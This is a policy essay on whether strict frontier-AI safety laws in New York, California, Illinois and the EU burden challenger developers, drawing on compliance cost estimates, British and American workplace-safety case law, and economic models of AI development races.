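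New York has used both a spending test and a revenue test. The version of RAISE that the governor signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to JD Supra. It also covered some cheaper models that a developer had trained on the output of a larger one. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the largest fines from $30 million to $3 million. Michigan's pending bill still uses spending, with thresholds of $5 million for one model and $100 million for all of a developer's models in a year. CSIS thinks the bill's drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million to train.

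Elm's case concerns computing power rather than money. Computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it gets rougher as training becomes more efficient. California's governor gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The EU lets its AI Office apply its stricter rules to a model below the computing threshold. California's technology department can recommend new definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least annually and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense than one based on training costs.

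These gaps would matter more under a leading-practice requirement than they do now. A company just below the threshold today avoids some paperwork and an audit. If every company above it had to match the strongest safeguards in the industry, the same company could save tens of millions of dollars a year by staying below, and might hold down its revenue or divide its business to do so. Counting affiliates makes dividing the business less effective but doesn't stop a company from holding down its revenue.

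### What the state laws cost a developer

California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) estimates the bill's cost to the state but not to developers. It reports that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff, and that planning a public computing cluster might cost another $2.5 million. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that the duties were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. That is probably true of Anthropic, but the comparison does not apply to a challenger that has no safety framework and would have to write one.

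New York requires large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering its law, but the statute does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or the number of companies. The method could matter a little to a smaller competitor. Suppose the work costs $2 million a year, as in California, and five companies register. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $400,000, which is 0.08% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold and a negligible share for Anthropic. If the shares were based on revenue, the smaller company would pay perhaps a few thousand dollars.

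Complying with all three states' laws should cost much less than three times as much as complying with one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard, since the big developers sell everywhere. The frameworks cover the same ten subjects, so one document could meet all three states' requirements. Where the deadlines differ, a developer can follow the shortest.

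Illinois adds the one expensive requirement, a yearly independent audit. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require this of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with frontier safety experts and no financial stake in the developer. The developer must give the auditor access to its unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

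The Act does not estimate what the audit will cost, but the work required allows a rough estimate. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency provisions, including its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether the framework is good. If five people spent ten weeks on the review at an assumed $400 an hour, it would cost $800,000, or 0.16% of revenue for a company just above the Act's revenue threshold. The fee could be several times higher in the first years, when few audit firms will have the required experience.

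The draft federal act would require more. Its auditors would need a government licence, would visit at least twice a year, and would assess whether the framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A leading-practice requirement would go further, because the auditor would have to compare each developer's safeguards with the best in the industry. Much of what the leader does is confidential, so either the leader would have to disclose it or the same few auditors would have to work for every developer.

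### The European estimates

The best-known figures on the cost of AI law come from Europe and concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking that the system complied would add €3,000 to €7,500. A customer using the system might spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff to oversee it.

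The Commission drew on a study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. They listed the tasks each requirement involved, estimated how long each would take and multiplied the hours by a wage. Their total for the same €170,000 system was higher, at about €29,000, or 17% of its value, partly because they included human oversight, which the Commission counted separately as the customer's expense. They also estimated that a company without a quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how it designs and checks its products) would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

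The most quoted claim is based on these last numbers. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller wrote that a small or medium-sized business with one high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000, enough to cut its profits by 40%. Mueller was at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. His €400,000 figure is almost exactly CEPS's highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance.

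CEPS objected that Mueller had presented an extreme case as typical. The full amount applies only to a firm with no quality management system, and a firm that already has one would pay much less to adapt it. The Commission also expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk. CEPS's argument is stronger, but a start-up is the sort of firm that would have no quality management system, so the high figure may be about right for some newcomers.

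Neither side estimated the cost of safety rules for frontier models. The Commission's proposal predated the Act's duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added after ChatGPT appeared. A supplier of recruitment software does not have to test whether its product could help someone make a pathogen, and it has no model weights that a foreign government would want to steal. Multiplying wages by hours would also leave out computing power, secure hardware and delay, which the previous figures suggest are the largest costs at the frontier.

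### An estimate made by language models

Rinehart suspected that official estimates were too low in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025). He therefore prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to take the role of a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed to comply with three rules.

The first rule was a risk assessment under California's consumer privacy law. After talking to people in the industry, the state's economists had estimated that the work would take 120 hours in the first year. Estimates from Claude and Grok ranged from 400 to 580 hours, while ChatGPT's ranged from 90 to 250. For later years, the state estimated 18 to 36 hours, and all three models' estimates were higher.

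This is weak evidence. The chatbots had no records from any company that had done the work. Their answers for a single rule ranged from 90 to 580 hours, and part of ChatGPT's range fell below the official figure. They were also trained on much of the same writing about regulation, so when two of them agree, they may only be repeating the same complaints. Rinehart admits that all the estimates are "heroic" and cannot be definitive, but still concludes that official estimates are systematically too low.

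His own results do not fully support that. The third rule, which the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, would have made companies with very large models or computing clusters report to the government every quarter. The department expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. ChatGPT's estimate of 280 hours and Grok's of 380 were close to the official number, and only Claude's estimate of 1,140 was far above it.

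Rinehart's long-run totals also seem to be wrong. California puts the cost of the risk assessment at $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which adds up to between $486 million and $765 million over ten years. Rinehart reports $4.4 billion to $7 billion from the same figures, about nine times as much, even though he discounts future costs, which should make his totals lower.

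His distrust of official numbers is better supported. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork burden in 2018. It found large errors in both directions, with one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

The privacy rule has little to do with frontier safety. It could apply to between 13,000 and 52,000 businesses that handle Californians' personal data, most of which have never trained an AI model. Even the highest estimate, 580 hours, would be trivial for a large frontier developer. At $148 an hour, the market rate Rinehart cites for a security consultant, that comes to about $86,000, or less than 0.02% of $500 million.

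The proposed reporting rule is much more relevant because it concerned the developers of the most advanced models. Three industry groups told the department that the estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low. The chief executive of a company that helps shops take cryptocurrency payments estimated the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500 for each developer. She had no obvious expertise in frontier labs, but even her upper figure is 0.16% of $500 million.

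### Small providers under the EU Code

Unlike the American states, the EU sets no revenue threshold for models with systemic risk, so a developer of any size has the same basic duties once it has used 10²⁵ operations to train a model. The AI Act calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized businesses to comply, and the Code of Practice provides some. These companies can include less detail in their model reports to the AI Office, to the extent that their size and capacity require it, and can ask the office for help with evaluations.

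The concession extends to "small mid-caps", a newer EU category just above medium-sized. The EU defines a medium-sized business as one with fewer than 250 employees and either up to €50 million in yearly turnover or up to €43 million in assets. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in assets. Companies that belong to a larger group generally have to count the whole group toward these limits.

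Dogwood has no turnover, so under these limits it would count as a medium-sized business if it had 100 employees and belonged to no larger group, despite spending $1.5 billion a year. A challenger with 900 employees and $300 million in revenue would get no concession in Europe, although in California it would have to produce little more than a short transparency report.

The Code eases reporting for small providers but holds their testing and security to the same standard as everyone else's. This seems right if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, since a pathogen designed with a small company's model would kill just as many people as one designed with a large company's. But reporting costs less than testing and security, so the Code reduces only the smaller part of a small provider's costs. The size of the larger part is unknown, since neither the Commission's 2021 figures nor CEPS's cover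 it.

### Which figures apply to a leading-practice requirement

A leading-practice requirement would make developers pay for the safeguards themselves and for documenting them and proving that they match the leader's. Published estimates of what AI laws cost cover almost only the documentation and proof. A company just over the American revenue threshold might pay $800,000 for an Illinois audit, $400,000 toward New York's regulator and, on the highest estimate, $815,500 for federal reporting. The total is about $2 million, or 0.4% of its revenue. The first two amounts rest on invented assumptions and the third on one outsider's guess, but all of them would have to be far too low before paperwork stopped anyone from developing frontier models.

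That is a reason to doubt that the existing state laws do much to protect the largest labs from competition. It is weak evidence about a rule that would make the same company match Anthropic's filters or data-centre security, because the state laws let each developer choose its own safeguards. Citing the low cost of SB 53 in support of a leading-practice requirement would be the same kind of mistake as citing the €400,000 figure against one.

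The European high-risk figures and the California privacy hours are irrelevant to the argument because they concern other companies doing other work. Scaling them up to fit a frontier lab would only hide that. The federal reporting estimate concerns the right companies but covers only one small duty. Illinois's audits should eventually provide a better figure, the market price of checking a frontier developer's safety work. The first audits are due in 2028, but the Act does not require anyone to disclose the fee.

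## Should a duty to prevent catastrophe give way to competition concerns?

The main reply to the charge that strict safeguards protect the largest labs is that they should not be relaxed even if they heavily burden challengers. If someone uses an AI model to start an epidemic, the victims suffer just as much when the developer is small. They did not choose the developer, and most never bought anything from it.

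### The argument for one standard

Defenders of strict AI safeguards argue that a developer's duty to strangers depends on how much danger it creates and what it would take to reduce that danger, not on how much money it has. Similarly, a restaurant that can't afford a refrigerator isn't allowed to serve spoiled chicken, even if closing it would send customers to a large chain across the street. If the law let a poor developer skip a safeguard, it would in effect subsidize the developer, which would keep the money while strangers bore a risk they hadn't agreed to.

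If preventing catastrophe takes priority over competition, a firm that cannot operate safely has no claim to operate. This argument is strong, but it doesn't fully justify requiring every developer to match the leading practice. It supports requiring small developers to keep the public at least as safe as large ones would, but it doesn't establish how safe the public must be or that every developer must use the same measures as the leader. Britain and the United States have settled similar questions differently in workplace safety law.

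### British law and the size of the firm

The British rule goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a mine owner's duty to keep the roof and sides of a road in a coal mine secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable, according to a digest of the case by the legal charity CASCAIDr, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017). Under Lord Justice Asquith's test, the owner had to show that the sacrifice "in money, time or trouble" was grossly out of proportion to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, "the less will be the weight to be given to the factor of cost".

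Neither formula includes the owner's wealth. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells its inspectors that a firm's ability to afford a safeguard "is not a legitimate factor". HSE says it cannot consider firms' size or finances because it must give them all "a level playing field". This guidance is HSE's interpretation of the law, and courts can overrule it.

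The courts have said much the same. *R v F Howe and Son (Engineers) Ltd*, a 1998 Court of Appeal case, involved an engineering company with 12 employees and a yearly profit of £26,969. In August 1996, a vacuum machine with a damaged cable electrocuted Giles Smith, a 20-year-old employee who was cleaning the factory floor. Someone had disabled the circuit breaker that should have cut the power, and the company had not tested it in 13 months.

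The company pleaded guilty to four offences and appealed against its fines. Mr Justice Scott Baker said that the standard of care was the same whatever a company's size or financial strength, according to The Independent's *Friday Law report* (1998). A small firm without its own safety experts could ask HSE for help. But the court held that a company's resources should affect its punishment, and cut the fines from £48,000 to £15,000.

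In *R v F Howe & Son (Engineers) Ltd*, the court came closer than in any of the other cases here to saying that an unsafe firm should close. It said some offences may be so serious that the defendant "ought not to be in business", as quoted in a summary by Thompsons, a trade-union law firm. The court was discussing fines, which it thought should not normally threaten a company with bankruptcy, and was making an exception for the gravest breaches of the ordinary standard. It did not say that a company must close if it cannot afford the best equipment in its industry.

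Scottish judges were harsher on a poor defendant in *HM Advocate v Munro & Sons (Highland) Ltd* (2009), a High Court of Justiciary case. A 30-tonne loader had broken its chains, rolled off a haulage company's trailer and crushed a car, killing a passenger. The trial judge gave most weight to what the company could pay and fined it £3,750. The appeal judges called this a mistake and raised the fine to £30,000, more than the £18,854 profit in the accounts the trial judge had relied on.

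British law therefore adjusts the penalty to the firm's means and keeps the duty the same. In a later case, the Court of Appeal explained that a fine that hardly affects a multinational might put a small company out of business.

The British approach is less even-handed between old and new installations. Under HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*, a new plant must meet current good practice, but an existing plant must meet it only as far as the relevant law requires. Adding equipment to an old plant often costs more than designing it into a new one, so the same test can require less of the old plant. If regulators treated data centres this way, an incumbent might keep an older one with weaker security while a challenger had to build to the latest standard. That would help the incumbent and depart from the principle that the public should get the same protection whoever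 runs the system.

### Affordability and gross disproportion

Whether a safeguard is worth its cost depends on how much expected harm it prevents, not on whether the developer can afford it. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and makes a $100 billion disaster less likely. On a powerful model, it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by 1 in 500, so it is worth $100 billion ÷ 500, or $200 million a year. On a weaker model, which would be less useful to an attacker, it lowers the yearly chance by only 1 in 10,000, so it is worth $10 million a year.

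| | Powerful model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the yearly chance of disaster | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Value of the reduction | $200 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cost divided by value | 0.5 | 10 |

Neither calculation includes the developer's wealth. A developer with a $250 million budget would have to buy the safeguard for the powerful model, even though this would use 40% of its budget. A developer with $25 billion might have a good case for refusing to buy it for the weaker model, even though this would use only 0.4% of its money.

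Whether ten times the value counts as gross is a close call, because HSE has no fixed formula. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The plant will run for 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year. At 2003 prices, with each death valued at £1,336,800, removing the risk would be worth £9,283. HSE thinks a multiplier of more than 10 is unlikely in such a case, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. The safeguard for the weaker model is at that limit, and the developer would have to justify refusing it.

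A developer's size can still matter because a company with few customers has fewer people who can misuse its model, so a filter may prevent less harm. But a single attacker could cause a catastrophe, and attackers can choose the model with the weakest filter. Someone who steals a model's weights can do the same damage however many customers the model had.

Delay counts as part of the sacrifice too, since Asquith included time. Under the checklist, a company can count output that it loses for good in full, but little more than the interest on output that it merely postpones. If a developer received $1 billion in sales six weeks late, the interest at 5% a year would be about $6 million. But AI models go out of date within months, so some of those sales would never arrive, and a developer could reasonably count the lost sales in full.

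### Feasibility in American law

American law on toxic substances at work uses a different test. A 1970 statute tells the Secretary of Labor to set the standard that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible". The D.C. Circuit interpreted that phrase in *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), a case about asbestos dust. The government had immediately limited the dust to 5 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, with the limit falling to 2 fibres in July 1976. The unions complained that the stricter limit would take effect two years later than the government's research institute had suggested.

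The judges held that Congress had chosen to require safeguards even if they made production much more expensive. But they also held that a "prohibitively expensive" standard is not feasible, so the Secretary could consider the industry's finances when he chose the date.

The judges thought the law could accept that an employer that had lagged behind the rest of its industry in protecting workers might be unable to comply in time and go out of business. They were more cautious about changes that only a few leading firms could make quickly. In that case, delay might be necessary to keep the standard from concentrating the industry.

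This distinction is close to the one between typical and leading practice. Cedar, the hypothetical developer with weak safeguards, is like the lagging employer, and Birch, whose safeguards are typical, is like the firms that might need more time. The ruling supports making Cedar catch up quickly, even if it goes out of business, and giving Birch longer to match Alder. It does not support exempting Birch, because the asbestos industry still had to meet the stricter limit in 1976.

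A newly founded challenger fits neither description well. The lagging employer's failure is easier to accept because it had neglected its workers while others in its industry protected theirs, but a company that started last year has not had time to build up a similar record.

Seven years later, cotton producers argued that the government should have to compare the costs and benefits of a limit on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. The government and the unions replied that Congress had already made that comparison when it wrote the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with them in *American Textile Manufacturers v. Donovan* (1981). It held that the statute does not require a cost-benefit analysis for such standards and suggested that the statute might even forbid one, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1981). The standards still had to be feasible, as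 the D.C. Circuit (1979) had said when it heard the case.

British law compares a safeguard's cost with its benefit and disregards whether the firm can pay. American law on toxic substances does not require that comparison but considers whether the industry can pay. The $100 million safeguard for the weaker model is a borderline case under the British approach. Under the American approach, a regulator might be able to require it if most developers could afford it and the risk was significant.

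In both countries, a firm could not tighten its rivals' legal duties simply by improving its own conduct. The Secretary of Labor held a hearing and took expert evidence before setting the asbestos limits. In *Munro*, a government code of practice set the standard for securing the loader. These cases support holding rich and poor firms to one standard, but not letting the richest firm choose it.

### When the leader's measure adds little safety

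The first objection to the reply is that the leader's most expensive measure may do very little. Suppose Alder runs a filter that costs $10 million a year and stops 95% of dangerous requests. Alder then hires a monitoring team for $90 million a year, which raises that to 96%. If stopping every dangerous request would be worth $200 million a year, each percentage point is worth $2 million. The filter provides $190 million of protection for $10 million. The team provides $2 million of protection for $90 million, so it costs 45 times what it is worth.

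A literal requirement to match leading practice would make Birch hire the team, but a duty to protect people equally need not go that far. Under the gross-disproportion test, Birch could be excused from hiring the team but still required to run the filter. HSE counts only the costs that are necessary to reduce the risk, with "no gold plating or deluxe measures". It will also accept a different method if the remaining risk is no greater than good practice would leave. HSE warns that a practice may be inadequate even if everyone in the industry follows it, so weakening the duty to match the leader would not reduce it to a duty to do whatever most companies do.

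The British test only partly solves the problem. HSE tells inspectors to compare each option with the present situation, and to require the option that leaves the least risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. If Birch has no safeguards at all and Alder's filter and team count as one option, the package costs $100 million and is worth $192 million. It passes easily because the filter's high value makes up for the team's poor value. To avoid this, a regulator would have to judge each addition separately.

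That requires knowing what each addition achieves, and for many AI safeguards nobody knows. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that many safety practices are still new and that regulators have limited expertise. They recommend that governments at first require broad principles for most safeguards, oversee closely how companies follow them, and write more detailed rules later. This would let Birch reach Alder's results by other means, but with less certainty about what counts as compliance. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle that uncertainty, which is more plausible for a company with a large legal department than for a new challenger.

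This objection therefore rules out a duty to copy every measure the leader adopts, but not a duty to match the leader's results where the improvement is worth the cost.

### Lost competition as a cost to the public

If a safeguard drives a challenger out of the market, customers lose as well as the challenger's investors. Ryan's estimate for cement shows that the costs to customers can be large. HSE's test omits them because the checklist lets a company count only the costs it bears itself.

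Suppose a challenger's low prices save the public $300 million a year. The law then requires the $100 million safeguard, which would remove nearly all the risk from the challenger's model, a benefit worth $200 million. If the challenger pays for the safeguard and stays in the market, society gains $100 million a year. If it leaves, the public avoids the risk but loses the savings, for a net loss of $100 million a year. Leaving aside the investors' losses, the requirement is worthwhile only if the challenger is more likely to stay than to leave. The requirement would pass a test that ignored competition even if the challenger were more likely to leave.

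Defenders of the strict rule can reply that customers enjoy the lower prices, while an epidemic could kill people who never used the product, and a discount for one person does not make up for the death of another. This is a good reason to give safety extra weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring competition. HSE's figure of £1,336,800 for a death shows that British safety law already trades lives against money. Cheaper AI might also save lives, for example by speeding up medical research.

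A better reply is that a legislature or agency should weigh the loss of competition when it writes the rule for the whole industry, rather than leaving inspectors to weigh it for each firm. If an inspector excused any firm that could not afford a safeguard, careful rivals would lose business to a competitor that had saved money by going without it. Firms would also have a reason to claim they could not afford it. Such leniency distorts competition too, which is why HSE speaks of a level playing field. The judges in *Hodgson* let the Secretary of Labor consider competition across the industry when he chose the date for the asbestos limit.

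So the objection shows that a regulator should consider competition when designing the rule, but it doesn't justify exempting a firm because it is poor. The objection may be stronger or weaker than in this example if market concentration itself changes the chance of a catastrophe.

Open-weight models are a harder case because some safeguards, such as keeping a model's weights secret, would rule them out. HSE says that its inspectors could not reject a design if the "very essence or ethos" of the business depended on it, and would instead have to ask how to reduce its risks. HSE expects such cases to be rare. But the checklist also says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. An open-weight developer would rely on the first principle and its critics on the second, and neither document specifies how dangerous a model must be before the second prevails.

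### When nobody knows the probability

The figures of 1 in 500 and 1 in 10,000 are invented, and critics can say the same of any real estimate. If the safeguard reduced the yearly chance of disaster by only 1 in a million, it would be worth $100,000 and would cost a thousand times that. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to help choose between these numbers. HSE accepts that some inputs to its calculations may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. For AI, two sincere estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand.

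One answer is to put the burden of proof on the developer. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide to the duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", presumes that a firm should adopt a safeguard unless it can show that the effort and expense would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. In the paper's example, a system is too dangerous if it has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

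The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing, but it doesn't produce that evidence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that methods for AI safety cases are at an early stage and that nobody yet knows how to show reliably that much more dangerous systems are safe. They also report criticism that safety cases in other industries can give false assurance. If a regulator demanded proof that no one could give, no developer could release a model. If it accepted the best available argument, developers with large research teams would probably have an advantage.

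Another answer is that governments often have to act before the science is complete. In the *Hodgson* case, the Secretary of Labor had no reliable data on how much harm particular levels of asbestos would do, and he chose a low limit because the possible illnesses were so severe. The judges called this a policy choice between protecting workers too little and too much, and said he had to explain his reasons in such cases.

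The comparison with AI is only partial, because asbestos had already killed or disabled thousands of workers, and the doubt was about how much dust was dangerous. The Supreme Court restricted how far regulators can act under uncertainty in its 1980 *Benzene* decision, a year before *Donovan*. It struck down an exposure limit for benzene because the government had not first shown a significant risk to workers, as the Environmental Law Reporter explains. An AI regulator who followed *Benzene* would need more than a bare possibility of catastrophe. The regulator would need evidence that the danger was significant, such as tests in which a model gave real help to someone trying to make a weapon.

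It also helps to split the estimate into a part that tests can measure and a part they cannot. Tests can show roughly what share of attacks a filter stops, as Sharma and colleagues did for Claude. Suppose a $100 million filter would prevent 90% of disasters. It would pay for itself if the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster without it were above 1 in 900. If regulators allowed costs of up to ten times the benefit, a chance of 1 in 9,000 would be enough. People may still disagree about whether the true chance is that high, but they would have one number to argue about instead of two. This does not work for embedded evaluators, because nobody has measured how many disasters they would prevent.

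Uncertainty weakens the argument for expensive safeguards much more than the argument for cheap ones. A $1 million safeguard against a $100 billion disaster is worth buying if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by 1 in 100,000, so people with very different fears about AI could agree to require it. A $1 billion safeguard has to lower that chance by 1 in 100, or by 1 in 1,000 with the multiplier of ten, and few people could show that it does. Expensive safeguards are also the most likely to shut out a challenger, so the moral argument for overriding competition concerns is most dependent on evidence that nobody yet has in the cases where those concerns are strongest.

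## Would a more concentrated AI industry be safer or more dangerous?

If a strict rule drove challengers out of the market, fewer companies would build powerful AI. Customers would lose out, but the chance of a catastrophe might also change. Shielding the largest labs from competition would itself protect the public if having fewer developers made a catastrophe less likely, but the rule could undermine the safety it was meant to provide if having fewer developers made one more likely. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematical models and expert opinion, because there are no past AI catastrophes to compare.

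### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

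A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to a rival. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. That costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

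s = µ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams choose s = 0.2 and run an 80% risk. In a bigger field each team is less likely to win, so it worries less about the danger in its own AI, but it gains as much as before from cutting a corner.

The result changes with what the teams know and with µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than corner-cutting. The formulas give these risks of disaster for e = 0.5:

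| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 6 | Five teams, µ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but five teams are safer than two when skill matters most and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete.

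The model assumes that there is a single prize and that only the winner can cause a disaster. An essay in Lawfare argues that the race metaphor fails because there is no finish line and because knowledge leaks, so a leader's progress often helps its rivals catch up. If coming second is still worth a lot, e is small and the teams take fewer risks.

The model also doesn't include a government. If an enforced law held every team to s = 0.9, the risk would be 10% with two teams or with twenty. So the model supports a common safety standard, but with that standard in place, it gives a reason to want fewer competitors only to the extent that companies can still cut corners on safety in ways the law doesn't cover.

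### Later race models

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms share a fixed pool of resources and divide them between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed, and the AI they build is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect the outcome to be bad for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

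Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, since extra resources can make a small field safer. But in the same model, adding a competitor can also reduce the risk if it is a publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts the risk of catastrophe from an AI race at 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, so these figures don't measure how dangerous AI really is. Gan also assumes that, at a given speed, the industry's total danger is the same however many labs there are. When Gan instead gives each lab its own fixed amount of danger, extra labs do not always make the others race harder, though the total risk still rises between one lab and five.

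Gan's results on rules are more directly relevant to a requirement to match the strongest safeguards. Making all three labs use 25% of their computing power for safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk from 75% to about 54%. The labs cancel part of the benefit by racing faster in response. A shared speed limit lowers the risk to 6% on its own and to 4% when combined with the extra safety work. In this model, matching the best safeguards reduces the risk about as much as removing one of the three labs, and a shared speed limit reduces it far more than either.

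Two other models suggest that the number of firms is only part of the problem. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, let two firms choose when to release a product that may be unsafe. Competition can make both release it too early, especially if their technologies are similar. It can also make each wait for the other to find out whether the product is safe. A monopolist avoids the race but releases at the right time only if

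harm it does not pay for / harm it pays for = customers' benefit / its profit

If a monopolist would pay $1 billion of a $100 billion disaster, others would bear 99 times its loss, so the left side is 99. Its customers would have to gain 99 times its profit for the two sides to be equal. If they gained less, the monopolist would release too early even without a rival.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can watch and respond to each other. When the risk of disaster is low they race, and when it is high enough they can restrain themselves without government intervention. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder if the firms can hide their internal models, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of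 safety once and cannot react. Learning about rivals can also make a race less intense if a team finds that it is far behind and gives up, a possibility that *Information Hazards in AI Races* takes from earlier research.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied people playing a simple race game. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them 1.5 steps but raised the risk of a setback. Fear of falling behind pushed players toward unsafe moves. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, and the experiment did not vary the number of rivals, so it provides evidence about trailing competitors, not about concentration. If the finding applies to companies, it is a reason to hold challengers to the same safeguards as the leaders.

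On the whole, danger in these models tends to rise with the number of unregulated developers. The models give much weaker support to a rule that protects the public by shrinking the industry, because a common rule reduces the modeled risk without removing any developers.

### Supervision and dependence

Vipra and Korinek (2023) report in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that safety researchers have argued that a few developers are easier to monitor than many. For example, an agency with 60 inspectors could assign 20 to each of three companies, but only four to each of fifteen.

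The agency might find it harder to punish one of three suppliers than one of fifteen, because customers would have fewer alternatives and a halt could disrupt hospitals, banks and the government itself. An article in The American Conservative predicts that as federal agencies come to rely on their AI suppliers, especially in the military, they will protect those companies from setbacks until they are "too big to fail". Vipra and Korinek argue that large profits would also pay for more lobbying, which could weaken the enforcement of safety rules.

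Regulators also depend on the industry for expertise. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* that self-regulation is not enough, and that governments should develop safety standards, require developers to register, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. The paper's 24 authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A regulator would want advice from such people, and would have trouble finding enough experts with no stake in the result. Anderljung and colleagues propose having many different groups help write the standards, which would reduce this dependence. If governments used licences, companies that held them would still have a reason to lobby over who else received one.

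A small number of companies wouldn't necessarily move slowly, either. Vipra and Korinek point out that monopoly profits could pay for larger models, and that dominant companies could put pressure on chip suppliers and skilled workers. A concentrated industry might therefore attract more resources overall, which challenges the assumption that firms share a fixed pool.

Vipra and Korinek expect the frontier to be concentrated anyway, since training a model costs a great deal and serving another customer costs little. They recommend keeping the market open to newcomers while regulating the leaders somewhat like public utilities. Their 2023 case relies mostly on economic reasoning. Nobody in this debate has measured whether regulators supervise three AI companies better than fifteen, so concentration could make supervision either easier or harder.

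### Shared failures and the pressure to be trustworthy

Whether concentration makes failures more dangerous depends on the kind of disaster. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw each year, and flaws in different models are independent.

| | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one fails | 5% | 23% |
| Chance that all fail in the same year | 5% | About 1 in 3 million |

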